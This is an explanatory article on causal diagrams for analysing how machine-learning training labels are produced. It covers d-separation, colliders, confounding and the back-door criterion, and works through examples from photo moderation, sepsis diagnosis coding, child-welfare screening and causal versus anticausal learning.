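# Causal diagrams for reasoning about where machine learning training labels come from

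## What a causal diagram says and how to read it

A causal diagram shows which variables in a process directly influence which others. Each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these diagrams to work out what they can learn about cause and effect from data when nobody has run an experiment. They can also describe how a dataset was produced, including the labels in a machine learning training set. A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Somebody picked each example, a person or a program judged it, and a system stored the judgement as the label.

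Suppose a photo-sharing site wants a model to spot photographs that break its rules. In one week, users upload 8,000 photographs and flag 4,000 of them as objectionable. Half of all the uploads are blurry, and blur is unrelated to flagging. The site sends a photograph to annotators, people paid to judge it, if it is blurry, flagged or both. An annotator labels each one "breaks the rules" or "allowed". The week's training set holds 6,000 photographs with one label each. The file doesn't show why 2,000 uploads are missing, whether the annotators could see the flags, or how they handled blurry photographs. These facts affect what a model trained on the file will learn, and a causal diagram is a way to write them down.

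### Nodes, arrows and missing arrows

The diagram for the photographs needs five variables, or nodes:

- Y*, the target: whether the photograph in fact breaks the rules
- F: whether a user flagged it
- B: whether it is blurry
- S, the selection indicator: 1 if the site sent it to annotators, 0 otherwise
- Y, the recorded label: "breaks the rules", "allowed", or blank if no annotator saw it

The diagram has an arrow Y* → F because users flag rule-breaking pictures more often than harmless ones, and Y* → Y because annotators respond to what a picture shows. The arrows F → S and B → S are there because flags and blur determine which pictures go to annotators, and S → Y is there because the label stays blank for the rest. The photograph itself, which is the model's input and has blur as one of its features, is left out to keep the drawing small.

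A node's parents are the nodes with arrows straight into it, so the parents of S are B and F. A path is any sequence of adjacent arrows, whichever way they point, so B → S ← F is a path between blur and flagging. On a directed path every arrow points forward, as in Y* → F → S → Y. The reference entry *Causal Diagrams* (2017) calls the first variable on a directed path an ancestor of the last, and the last a descendant of the first. A causal diagram is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, where acyclic means that no directed path leads from a node back to itself. Real processes do contain feedback, and the textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* deals with it by splitting the loop into successive events. If this week's labels changed what users flag next week, the two weeks' flags would be separate nodes.

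Most of a diagram's content is in its missing arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that a missing arrow is a claim that the direct effect is exactly zero. An arrow only allows for a direct effect, which may be tiny. Here, five of the ten pairs of nodes have no arrow. The missing arrow from F to Y is a claim that flags do not sway annotators, perhaps because the labelling screen hides them. The missing arrow from B to Y is a claim that annotators judge blurry pictures exactly as they judge sharp ones, which is doubtful. Because there is no arrow from Y* to S, rule-breaking affects the routing only through flags. Blur also has no arrow to or from either flagging or rule-breaking.

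Leaving out a variable can be just as strong a claim. A hidden factor that influenced both blur and flagging would have to appear in the diagram, either as a node or, by convention, as a double-headed arrow between the two. These claims don't come from the data file. *Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes a diagram as a theory fitted to one particular dataset and built from prior research, expert advice and intuition. Its example diagram of how college affects earnings has no arrow from a person's background and ability to earnings, and the chapter invites readers who disagree to draw one.

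### The equations and probabilities behind the arrows

Each node stands for an equation. Its general form is V = f(parents of V, ε), where f is some function and ε, the noise term, gathers every influence on V that the diagram leaves out. For the photographs:

F = f_F(Y*, ε_F)

S = 1 if B = 1 or F = 1, and 0 otherwise

Y = f_Y(Y*, S, ε_Y)

The noise in F includes how many people happened to scroll past the picture, and the noise in Y includes annotators' accidental mistakes. The routing rule has no noise. B and Y* have no parents, so noise alone determines their values. You can reason with the diagram without knowing the functions f_F and f_Y.

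These structural equations have a direction, unlike ordinary algebraic equations. In an example of Pearl's, a disease of severity x produces a symptom of severity y = βx + u. Algebra permits the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, but read causally, that would mean symptoms cause diseases. The arrow from disease to symptom rules out this reading. Structural equations are also meant to be autonomous, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. If the site rewrites its routing rule, users go on flagging as before. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main formal approaches to causation, caution that autonomy can fail, for instance when giving a treatment also changes how someone measures the outcome.

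If the noise terms are independent of one another, the diagram also simplifies the probabilities. The joint distribution of any five variables is a product of five factors, each conditional on all the variables before it. Under the diagram each factor needs only the parents:

P(y*, b, f, s, y) = P(y*) P(b) P(f | y*) P(s | b, f) P(y | y*, s)

For variables V₁ to Vₙ in general, P(v₁, …, vₙ) is the product over all i of P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ). Even in this example, the joint distribution of four yes-or-no variables and a three-valued label has 47 free numbers, while the factored version has 16. The reduction comes entirely from the missing arrows. With arrows between all ten pairs of variables, the product could represent any joint distribution.

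### Chains, forks and colliders

Association travels along paths, and whether a path transmits it depends on which of three arrow patterns occurs at each node between its ends.

In a chain such as Y* → F → S, the first node influences the last through the middle node, and holding the middle node fixed removes the association between them. Rule-breaking pictures reach the annotators more often because users flag them more often. Among flagged pictures, rule-breaking makes no further difference to S, since the site sends every flagged picture to the annotators. Among unflagged pictures, only blur affects S.

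In a fork, such as F ← Y* → Y, the middle node is a common cause of the other two. In the training set, flagged pictures are labeled "breaks the rules" more often than unflagged ones, even though annotators never see the flags. This association disappears when we hold Y* fixed by looking only at pictures that really break the rules.

A collider is a node where two arrows meet head to head, as in B → S ← F, and it works the other way round. Left alone, a collider stops association. Holding it fixed lets association through. The week's uploads show how:

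| Photograph | Uploaded | Sent to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry, flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Blurry, not flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sharp, flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sharp, not flagged | 2,000 | 0 |

Users flagged half of the blurry uploads and half of the sharp ones. Among the pictures sent to annotators, they had flagged half of the blurry ones and all of the sharp ones. This difference arises because sharp pictures were sent to annotators only if users flagged them, not because blur discourages flagging. Statisticians call the effect Berkson's paradox. Pearl illustrates it with two fair coins. Once a witness reports that at least one landed tails, the outcomes become dependent, because heads on one coin means tails on the other.

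A weaker version of the effect appears when an analyst holds fixed a descendant of the collider. Suppose the site keeps a backup of 90% of the pictures it sent to annotators and 30% of those it did not. Each of the three groups that were sent contributes 1,800 pictures to the backup, and the sharp, unflagged group contributes 600. In the backup, half of the blurry pictures are flagged, compared with 75% of the sharp ones. The association is weaker because being in the backup is only partial evidence that a picture went to annotators.

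The rule of d-separation (the d is for "directional") puts these patterns together. A set C of nodes blocks a path if either of these holds:

1. the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in C;
2. the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in C.

If C blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them, and the two variables are independent given C in every distribution that the diagram can generate.

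By this rule, blur (B) and the recorded label (Y) can be associated in the training set even though annotators treat blurry and sharp pictures alike. Every picture in the set has S = 1, so S is in C. Two paths join B and Y. Holding S fixed blocks the chain B → S → Y but opens B → S ← F ← Y* → Y, where S is a collider. Suppose that 40% of flagged pictures and 10% of unflagged ones break the rules, and that annotators make no mistakes. All the sharp pictures in the set have flags, so 40% of them are labelled "breaks the rules". Only half of the blurry ones have flags, so 25% of them get that label. A model trained on this set could learn to treat blur as evidence that a picture follows the rules.

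Adding F to C closes the path again, because F is the middle of the chain S ← F ← Y*. The diagram therefore implies that among flagged pictures in the training set, blurry and sharp ones have the label equally often. The site can check this if it has kept the flags. A clear difference would mean that the diagram is wrong somewhere, perhaps in omitting an arrow from B to Y. Pearl observes that no single causal assumption can be tested by itself in such data, but that the assumptions together often have testable consequences like this one.

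Data cannot determine the direction of every arrow. Wang and colleagues note that the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply only that A and C are independent given B, so tests of independence cannot distinguish them. Variables connected by an open path may also show no association, because two influences can cancel. Exact cancellation occurs in a measure-zero set of the distributions that fit a given diagram, but near-cancellation is common enough to mislead a statistical test.

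### Seeing and doing

An analyst can use the diagram to predict the effect of an intervention as well as what the data would show. Among flagged uploads, 40% break the rules. If a moderator flagged every upload, the share of rule-breakers among flagged uploads would fall to 25%, the share among all uploads, because flagging a photograph does not change its content. In symbols, P(Y* = 1 | F = 1) is 0.40 and P(Y* = 1 | do(F = 1)) is 0.25.

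The notation do(x) stands for setting a variable X to the value x from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. In the equations, this means deleting the equation for X, putting the constant x in its place and leaving every other equation alone. In the diagram, it means erasing all arrows into X. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) works out how closely the two operations correspond, including for diagrams with arrows that the equations never use. In the product of probabilities, the factor for X drops out. Under do(F = f) the photographs follow

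P(y*, b, s, y | do(f)) = P(y*) P(b) P(s | b, f) P(y | y*, s)

which is the earlier product without P(f | y*). The users' reasons for flagging no longer matter, since the moderator has overridden them. Everything that comes before F keeps its old distribution, and only descendants of F can change.

### Confounding and the back-door criterion

Confounding is the most common reason that seeing and doing give different answers. Let D be a past decision, such as whether a doctor gave a drug, and let Y be the outcome the hospital recorded, which a model will later learn to predict. Doctors may give the drug mainly to severely ill patients, and severe illness also makes a bad outcome more likely. Severity, W, is then a confounder, meaning a common cause of D and Y. The diagram contains the fork D ← W → Y as well as the arrow D → Y. Treated patients may fare worse than untreated ones even if the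 drug helps.

Pearl rejects defining a confounder as anything associated with both the decision and the outcome, because a variable that lies between the two, such as the blood pressure that a drug lowers, is associated with both but does not confound them. The joint distribution alone is not enough to distinguish such a variable from a confounder, but the arrows in the diagram are.

A back-door path from D to Y is one that begins with an arrow into D. Such paths carry association that does not come from D's own effect. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a test for whether a set of measured variables W is enough to remove it. W satisfies the back-door criterion if

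1. no variable in W is a descendant of D, and
2. W blocks every back-door path from D to Y.

When both conditions hold, the effect of the decision follows from ordinary records by the adjustment formula

P(y | do(d)) = Σ_w P(y | d, w) P(w)

In the hospital, this means finding how often outcome y followed decision d among patients of each severity, then averaging those rates according to how common each severity is among all patients. The conditional probability P(y | d) averages the same rates but weights them by P(w | d), the distribution of severity among patients who got decision d. The formula also needs patients with each decision at every level of severity, since otherwise at least one of the rates cannot be estimated. *Directed Acyclic Graphs* tests this on 10,000 simulated people for whom college raises earnings by exactly 2 units. A raw regression gives 2.76, while controlling for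 family income, which blocks every back-door path in that diagram, gives 1.995.

The first condition is needed because adjusting for a consequence of D can bias the estimate. Controlling for blood pressure would remove the part of the drug's benefit that comes from lowering it. Adjusting for a by-product of blood pressure also biases the estimate. Blood pressure is a collider between the drug and its other causes, and Wang and colleagues show that holding the by-product fixed opens a spurious path through those causes.

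Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias, even when all of them precede the decision. In one of Pearl's diagrams, a variable affects both treatment and outcome, so the analyst needs to adjust for it. But that variable also has two causes, one that also affects the treatment and another that also affects the outcome, which makes it a collider on the path through those causes. Adjusting for it alone closes one back-door path but opens the one on which it is a collider, so the analyst must also adjust for another variable on that path.

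Sometimes no available set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion. If the hospital never recorded severity, for example, the path D ← W → Y stays open however many patients are on file. A causal effect is identifiable if it can be computed from the distribution of the observed variables together with the diagram's assumptions. It is not identifiable if two sets of equations can fit the diagram and generate identical observed data but give different values for the effect. An effect can be identifiable even without a set that satisfies the back-door criterion. Pearl gives the example of smoking and lung cancer with an unmeasured gene that might promote both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene has no direct influence on tar, then measuring tar is enough to recover the effect. Wang and colleagues describe a general algorithm that finds a formula for any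 identifiable effect.

### Where the framework came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal diagrams. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024), a history of the method, dates it to 1918 and describes its use in a 1920 study of coat colour in guinea pigs. Wright drew arrows to each animal's coat from heredity, the environment shared by a litter and irregularities in development. Assuming linear effects, he multiplied the coefficients along each path joining two relatives and added the products to express the correlation between them. He solved the resulting equations and attributed 42.2% of the variation in a randomly mated group to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which left little for the environment. Few statisticians took notice. Karl Pearson, who dominated the field, considered causation unscientific, but Dong argues that the unfamiliar notation and the lack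 of model-based thinking in statistics at the time also held the method back.

Social scientists rediscovered path diagrams several decades later. Judea Pearl's contribution, in the 1995 paper, was to drop the linear equations and let the functions take any form, so that conclusions depend only on the arrows. By 1960, econometricians already had the idea of representing an intervention by deleting an equation, and the statistician James Robins published the formula for interventions in 1986. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) then introduced the diagrams to epidemiologists to help them choose which variables to measure and control.

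A rival notation, potential outcomes, goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. It gives each patient two outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The hospital records only the outcome of the decision actually made, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. The two notations translate into each other for most purposes. Y(d) is the value that the equation for Y gives after do(d), and the probability that Y(d) = y equals P(y | do(d)). Finding a set W that blocks the back-door paths in a diagram corresponds to assuming, in potential outcomes, that D is independent of Y(d) given W, a condition called "ignorability". Pearl considers that assumption almost impossible to judge without a diagram. Defenders of potential outcomes value not having to explain how every variable in the system arises.

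Potential outcomes can also express questions that do(d) cannot. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss. Calling heads rather than tails has no effect on the expected winnings, but a person who called heads and lost would have won $10,000 by calling tails. Similarly, do(d) cannot directly express the drug's average effect among the patients who received it, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], because this effect concerns what would have happened to people whose actual treatment is already known. Answering such questions usually requires stronger assumptions, some of which no experiment could test. With one binary covariate, a binary treatment and a binary outcome, the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes has 127 free dimensions. Assuming ignorability reduces these to 123 and is enough to identify the average effect. Assuming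 a full set of structural equations with independent noise terms leaves only 19.

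## Drawing the diagram of a training label

A model can predict well without any knowledge of causes, and epidemiologists have generally treated prediction and causal inference as separate subjects, as Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues note in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020). The training file is enough to learn how the recorded label varies with the input. But users usually want to predict the target, often for kinds of cases that never entered the file. The file contains neither the target nor those cases, so predicting the target from the recorded labels requires assumptions about how the labels arose.

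### What training estimates and what users want

Given enough examples, a flexible classifier approaches P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1), the share of labelled cases with input x that have the label 1. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) states this result for patients whom doctors chose to test. The user wants P(Y* = 1 | X = x), the share of all cases with input x for which the target is true, in the population where the model will run.

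On the photo-sharing site with error-free annotators, 40% of the sharp pictures in the training set break the rules, compared with 25% of all sharp uploads. A model trained on the set would overestimate the chance that a new sharp picture breaks the rules, and testing it on other pictures from the same set would not reveal the error.

The law of total probability splits what training estimates into two factors:

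P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) = Σ_y* P(Y = 1 | y*, x, S = 1) P(y* | x, S = 1)

The first factor describes the labelling, and the second describes the target among labelled cases. The sum equals P(Y* = 1 | x) if the label matches the target in every labelled case and Y* and S are independent given X. The photographs meet only the first condition, because the model's input does not include flags, which leaves the path Y* → F → S open.

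Each kind of label bias corresponds to an arrow, or a pair of arrows, that breaks one of these conditions or changes what the user needs to know:

| Arrow | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Something other than Y* → Y | The label also reflects, for example, an annotator's habits |
| Y* → S, or Z → S where Z is also linked to Y* | Labelled cases differ from unlabelled ones with the same input |
| D → Y* or D → Y | The label reflects the decision that somebody took |
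| Z → D and Z → Y* | People who got different decisions already differed in ways the input does not show |
| Place or period → Y* | The same input carries a different risk where the model will run |

An arrow from D to Y* can matter even when every label is correct, because P(Y* | X) averages over the decisions people made in the past. A doctor who wants to know what would happen to a patient without treatment needs P(Y* | X, do(D = 0)) instead.

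### A procedure for drawing the diagram

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give six steps for datasets of medical images. The first is to gather facts about how people collected and annotated the images, and the drawing itself comes last. Garcea, Morra and Lamberti (2021), in *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets*, extend the steps to industrial uses, such as recognising wet roads in camera footage, and recommend that an expert in the field do the drawing or at least supervise it. For a label, the work can go in this order:

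1. Name the target, including whom it concerns and when.
2. Name exactly what the dataset stores.
3. List every person, instrument and program that affected the record.
4. Add the selection indicator, past decisions and hidden information.
5. Give a reason for each arrow and for each missing arrow.

For the last step, a practical test based on Garcea and colleagues' wording is whether changing A directly, with everything else held constant, would change the probability of B.

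### A worked example: a sepsis diagnosis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Suppose a hospital wants a model to warn nurses about sepsis in patients on its wards. The target, Y*, is whether a patient will have sepsis six hours from now. The hospital takes the training label, Y, from its discharge records, setting it to 1 if a record contains a sepsis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard catalogue of diagnoses.

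The second step is already difficult because there is no agreed set of sepsis codes. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data* (Vogel and Cordier, 2025) examined more than 2.6 million adult hospital stays in Switzerland. About 2.4% had a code that names sepsis, while about 6.6% had a combination of codes for infection and organ dysfunction, which researchers also use to identify it. Coders also usually enter the sepsis code after discharge and without a time stamp, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide to hospital data. The code therefore doesn't show whether a patient arrived with sepsis or developed it a week later.

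The diagram next needs the people who affected the record. A doctor has to recognise the sepsis, someone has to write it in the chart, and a coder has to translate the chart into codes. This gives the chain Y* → diagnosis → chart → Y. Vogel and Cordier cite a review by Schwarzkopf and colleagues of more than 10,000 cases at ten German hospitals, which measured the last link. Coders entered an explicit sepsis code for 61.8% of true cases when the chart named sepsis and 7.6% when it did not. Since coders sometimes enter the code without seeing the word, the diagram probably needs another arrow into Y, perhaps from test results. It also needs one from payment rules. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes how ICD codes help determine what Medicare pays a hospital for a stay in the United States, which gives the hospital a financial reason to care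 which codes its coders choose.

Differences in charting alone could distort the model's predictions. Suppose that 10% of patients on each of two wards have sepsis, that coders never enter the code for patients without it, and that Schwarzkopf's rates apply. Doctors name sepsis in the chart for 80% of true cases on the first ward and 20% on the second. The share of patients with the code is then 5.1% on the first ward and 1.8% on the second. A model that has the ward among its inputs would predict about a third as much risk for patients on the second ward as for those on the first, although the true risk is the same.

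The reviewers' verdicts are also recorded labels and have their own diagram. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four Tasmanian hospitals, raters agreed only 69.3% of the time on whether a code was accurate.

The fourth step adds three more kinds of node:

- Selection (S) is 1 for people with a discharge record. Access to care and willingness to seek it affect who has one, as the review *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* points out.
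- Past decisions (D) include ordering blood tests, which makes a diagnosis more likely, and giving antibiotics, which may stop an infection from becoming sepsis.
- Hidden information (Z) includes whatever the doctor noticed at the bedside but did not enter in the model's inputs. The doctor's experience and the coder's training also affect Y, and Vogel and Cordier's data record neither.

A different label would need a different diagram. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* defines sepsis by orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, together with discharge codes for organ dysfunction. D is then part of the definition of Y, so a patient whom nobody suspected of infection cannot have the label.

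Leaving an arrow out of the diagram also requires a reason. Vogel and Cordier's dataset covers about 38% fewer cases than the full Swiss hospital statistics because it excludes cases without complete cost data. They argue that this selection is independent of how coders label sepsis, since coders work shortly after discharge and a separate organisation cleans the data later. This timing is a good reason to leave out an arrow from S to Y, but it does not rule out a common cause. A hospital's type could affect both whether it reports costs and how well it codes, and Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that coding quality varied strongly between hospitals.

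### A general diagram for labels and decisions

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) drew a general diagram for models that help people make decisions in *Ground(less) Truth*. They based it on documented cases from courts, child welfare, medicine and hiring, and tested drafts by looking for counterexamples. Its nodes are the input X, hidden information Z, the decision D, the target Y* and the recorded label Y, which they call a proxy. Human decisions depend on X and Z, while an algorithm's predictions depend only on X. D covers both, since people may decide with the algorithm's help after deployment. Arrows run from D to Y* and to Y.

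The lines joining X and Z to the two outcomes have no arrowheads because their direction varies by field. The drawing therefore represents a family of causal diagrams, and an analyst has to choose the directions before applying d-separation. Some choices create a loop, which the analyst has to split by time. For example, sepsis causes a fever, the fever prompts treatment, and the treatment affects the sepsis.

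From this diagram Guerdan and colleagues derive five sources of bias: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. Which ones apply depends mainly on whether the decision can affect the outcome. When it can, they call the target decision-dependent, and all five biases can affect it. For example, treatment changes a patient's prognosis, and courts observe re-arrest only among defendants they have released. The number of jellybeans in a jar is decision-independent, because guessing it does not change it. They also treat labels from human annotators as decision-independent. For these targets they count only measurement error as a concern, and hidden information becomes an advantage, because a person may know something useful that the model does not.

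This division is useful but coarse. What the hospital did after a patient arrived does not affect whether the patient already had sepsis, but it does affect whether the record contains the code, since doctors had to order the tests. D therefore affects Y but not Y*. The division also understates the role of selection. The photo-sharing site's decisions do not change whether a picture breaks the rules, but its routing rule still distorted the training set. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that non-random data collection can cause problems in any setting, but their diagram lacks a separate node for it, which S provides.

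### Measurement models and prediction models

Guerdan and colleagues divide the development of a model into two steps. The first is a measurement model, which constructs an estimate of the target from the available records:

Ŷ* = F_m(X, Z_r, D, Y)

Z_r is information that developers have but the model will lack in use, such as a patient's race where the law forbids using it. The second step is a prediction model, which learns to predict that estimate from the input:

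Ŷ = F_p(X)

Some systems also give the prediction model the human's decision.

Developers can learn F_p from examples, but they have to base F_m on assumptions because no example contains Y*. One method in Guerdan and colleagues' survey uses the experts' decision as the label when experts decide consistently, and the recorded outcome otherwise. A developer who trains directly on Y also assumes a measurement model, Y* = Y. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) makes the same point about ordinary regression. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of predictions. In 66, the researchers assumed that the label equalled the target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

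Accuracy on held-out examples, which developers set aside during training, tests only the prediction model. The held-out labels came through the same doctors, charts and coders as the training labels, so this accuracy measures how closely Ŷ matches Ŷ*, not how closely Ŷ* matches Y*. A model that predicted 5.1% on one ward and 1.8% on the other would exactly match the rates in its held-out records.

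In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against three official definitions of sepsis in 198,494 hospital encounters. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the sepsis label above a random patient without it.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with the label | AUROC |
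|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its rankings of patients scored highest when checked against SEP-1. SEP-1 may pick out cases that are easier to distinguish, so the higher score does not make it the better measure of sepsis.

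Developers can check a measurement model indirectly. They can train on one proxy and test against others that experts consider relevant. Agreement is encouraging, but the diagram may show that the proxies share a cause other than the target. For example, two labels that both depend on a doctor suspecting sepsis will agree about patients whose sepsis the doctor missed. Developers can also use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how large the measurement error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Or they can simulate data in which they know Y*, though Guerdan and colleagues warn that the results may be overconfident if real errors arise differently from the simulated ones.

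### The Oracle Test

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) proposed a thought experiment for finding problems that better prediction cannot solve. The experiment is to imagine an oracle that predicts the recorded label perfectly for every person, and to ask which concerns remain.

Their own example was a tool for hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years if staff open an investigation. The developers chose removal as a proxy for severe maltreatment, partly because hotline staff do not decide on removals and so cannot directly cause the outcome the model predicts.

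An oracle would eliminate some of the tool's faults. Among investigated children with the top score, the authorities removed about 50% of Black children and 30% of white children, so the same score meant different risks. This is a prediction error. Four other concerns would remain:

- Removal may track maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others, because reporting and investigation rates differ.
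- Staff have to consider more than the risk of removal.
- A correct forecast does not explain why a removal will happen.
- It also does not show whether helping the family would prevent it.

For the sepsis model, the oracle would predict perfectly which patients will get the code. At Schwarzkopf's rates, it would still miss 38% of the sepsis patients whose charts name the condition and 92% of the others. Its predictions also wouldn't show nurses when to act.

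The Oracle Test can miss problems with selection, because an oracle is by definition right about every case. In Allegheny County, the developers trained and tested their models on 46,503 of the 76,964 referral records, the ones staff had chosen to investigate, although staff use the score before making that choice. Preliminary checks suggested that the models also worked for families whom staff turned away but investigated after another call soon afterwards. The checks could not include families with no later call.

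## Whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input

The diagram for the photo-sharing site left out the photograph, which is the model's input. To add the input X to a diagram, an analyst has to decide which way the arrow between X and the label points. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) divides prediction tasks by this direction. In a causal task, the input causes the label (X → Y), and the model predicts an effect from its cause. In an anticausal task, the label, or what it records, causes the input (Y → X), and the model predicts a cause from its effect. One of the paper's examples of an anticausal task is reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image.

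The direction may affect whether unlabelled data can improve a model, and whether the model will still work when its inputs change.

### The editing test

Castro and colleagues give a practical test for images. If digitally altering the image before anyone produced the label could have changed the label, the image causes the label.

Suppose a dataset pairs photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results. A pathologist examines the tissue, so editing the photograph would not change the result. The disease causes both the lesion's appearance and the biopsy result. Castro and colleagues treat the result as a stand-in for the disease, so the arrow runs from label to image and the task is anticausal. (Doctors order biopsies only for suspicious lesions, which is a separate problem of selection.) The same photographs could instead be labeled with a dermatologist's visual rating of "benign", "suspicious"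 or "malignant". Editing a photograph could change that rating, so the arrow runs from image to label and the task is causal.

Tumour outlines are also effects of the image. Radiologists draw them on a brain scan by eye, so changing the scan could move the outline, but redrawing the outline would not change the scan. The radiologists may also know the diagnosis, which adds an arrow from the disease to the outline but does not reverse the arrow from the scan to the outline.

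The test gives no clear answer for labels taken from radiology reports. A report partly describes the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests, which can matter more than anything in the image. Editing the image would then change some labels and not others, so the analyst has to find out what information the radiologists had.

A label that would stay the same if the image were edited may be a cause of the image, or the two may only share a common cause. Analysts often treat common-cause cases like anticausal ones.

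*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) holds that in most image datasets the label causes the image. This seems to conflict with the editing test, under which any label that annotators assign by looking at the image is an effect of it. The disagreement is partly over which label is meant, because the paper distinguishes a hidden clean label (Y*) from the noisy label in the file (Y). A diagram can include both, with the image (X) between them, as Y* → X → Y. For example, a cat in front of the camera causes the picture, and the picture causes an annotator to record "cat". Predicting the recorded label from the image is then causal, while predicting the clean label is anticausal.

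A model's inputs can also include both causes and effects of the label. A sepsis model might use a patient's age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and temperature, which sepsis affects. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theory, notes that the causal direction is often unknown, but that in medicine it may be fairly easy to separate the causes of an illness from its symptoms.

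### Text and the order of events

For text, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, look at whether the input or the label came first. The earlier one is typically the cause if someone produced the later one in response to it.

The sentiment of reviews has been classed as anticausal, because a customer's dislike of a product leads to a hostile review. If a stranger reads the review and labels its sentiment, the text causes the label and the task is causal. Even when the label is the reviewer's own opinion, the direction can be uncertain, because writing a review may help form the opinion. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) considers both directions for sentiment analysis.

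Two question-answering datasets also differ in direction. For SQuAD, annotators started from a passage and wrote questions that it answers, so predicting the answer from the question is anticausal. For Natural Questions, annotators started from search queries and found answers, so the same task is causal. Translation data usually mix the two directions. Some English–Spanish pairs were first written in English and others in Spanish, and developers commonly train on all of them together. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the direction of every pair.

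### Independent mechanisms and two predictions

The direction of the arrow has no consequences for prediction by itself, because any joint distribution can be split either way:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

When the relation is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the two directions can produce identical data, as *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) points out. The consequences of the causal direction come from an additional assumption, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the distribution of the cause, P(cause), and the mechanism that produces the effect, P(effect | cause), contain no information about each other. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change.

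This principle holds that the processes behind cause and effect are independent, although cause and effect themselves remain associated. Jin and colleagues give the example of one person who asks a question and another who answers it. Either could be replaced without affecting how the other behaves. The assumption is doubtful in a classroom, because a teacher may adjust the question to suit the student.

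The first prediction concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs show only how common different inputs are, which is P(X). In a causal task, P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y | X) is the mechanism, so better knowledge of P(X) does not help to estimate P(Y | X). In an anticausal task, the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and both quantities are built from them:

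P(x) = Σ_y P(x | y) P(y)

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

Unlabelled inputs may therefore help a model learn to predict the label. If photographs of melanomas and harmless moles form two distinct clusters, a model can find the clusters without labels, and a few biopsies can identify which one contains the melanomas. Semi-supervised methods often assume that inputs in one cluster share a label, or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues interpret these assumptions as links between P(X) and P(Y | X), which the principle allows in anticausal tasks but not in causal ones.

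The second prediction is that, mainly in causal tasks, P(Y | X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. In these tasks X is the cause, so a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism that produces Y. In an anticausal task, P(X) changes because P(Y) or P(X | Y) has changed, and either change will usually alter P(Y | X) too. For example, suppose that 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border. At a clinic where 10% of lesions are melanomas, 26% of lesions have an irregular border, and 31% of those are melanomas. At a clinic where 30% of lesions are melanomas, these figures rise to 38% and 63%.

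Schölkopf and colleagues point out that even when P(Y | X) stays the same, a model trained on limited data may fit well where training inputs were common and poorly where the new inputs fall.

### Tests of the predictions

Schölkopf and colleagues checked the first prediction against other researchers' published results. They used their own judgement to sort the datasets by causal direction, then compared the gains from unlabelled data. In one comparison of methods for predicting numerical values, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test could give with seven datasets). It usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). Their two comparisons for classification agreed with the prediction, but only four of the 34 datasets were causal.

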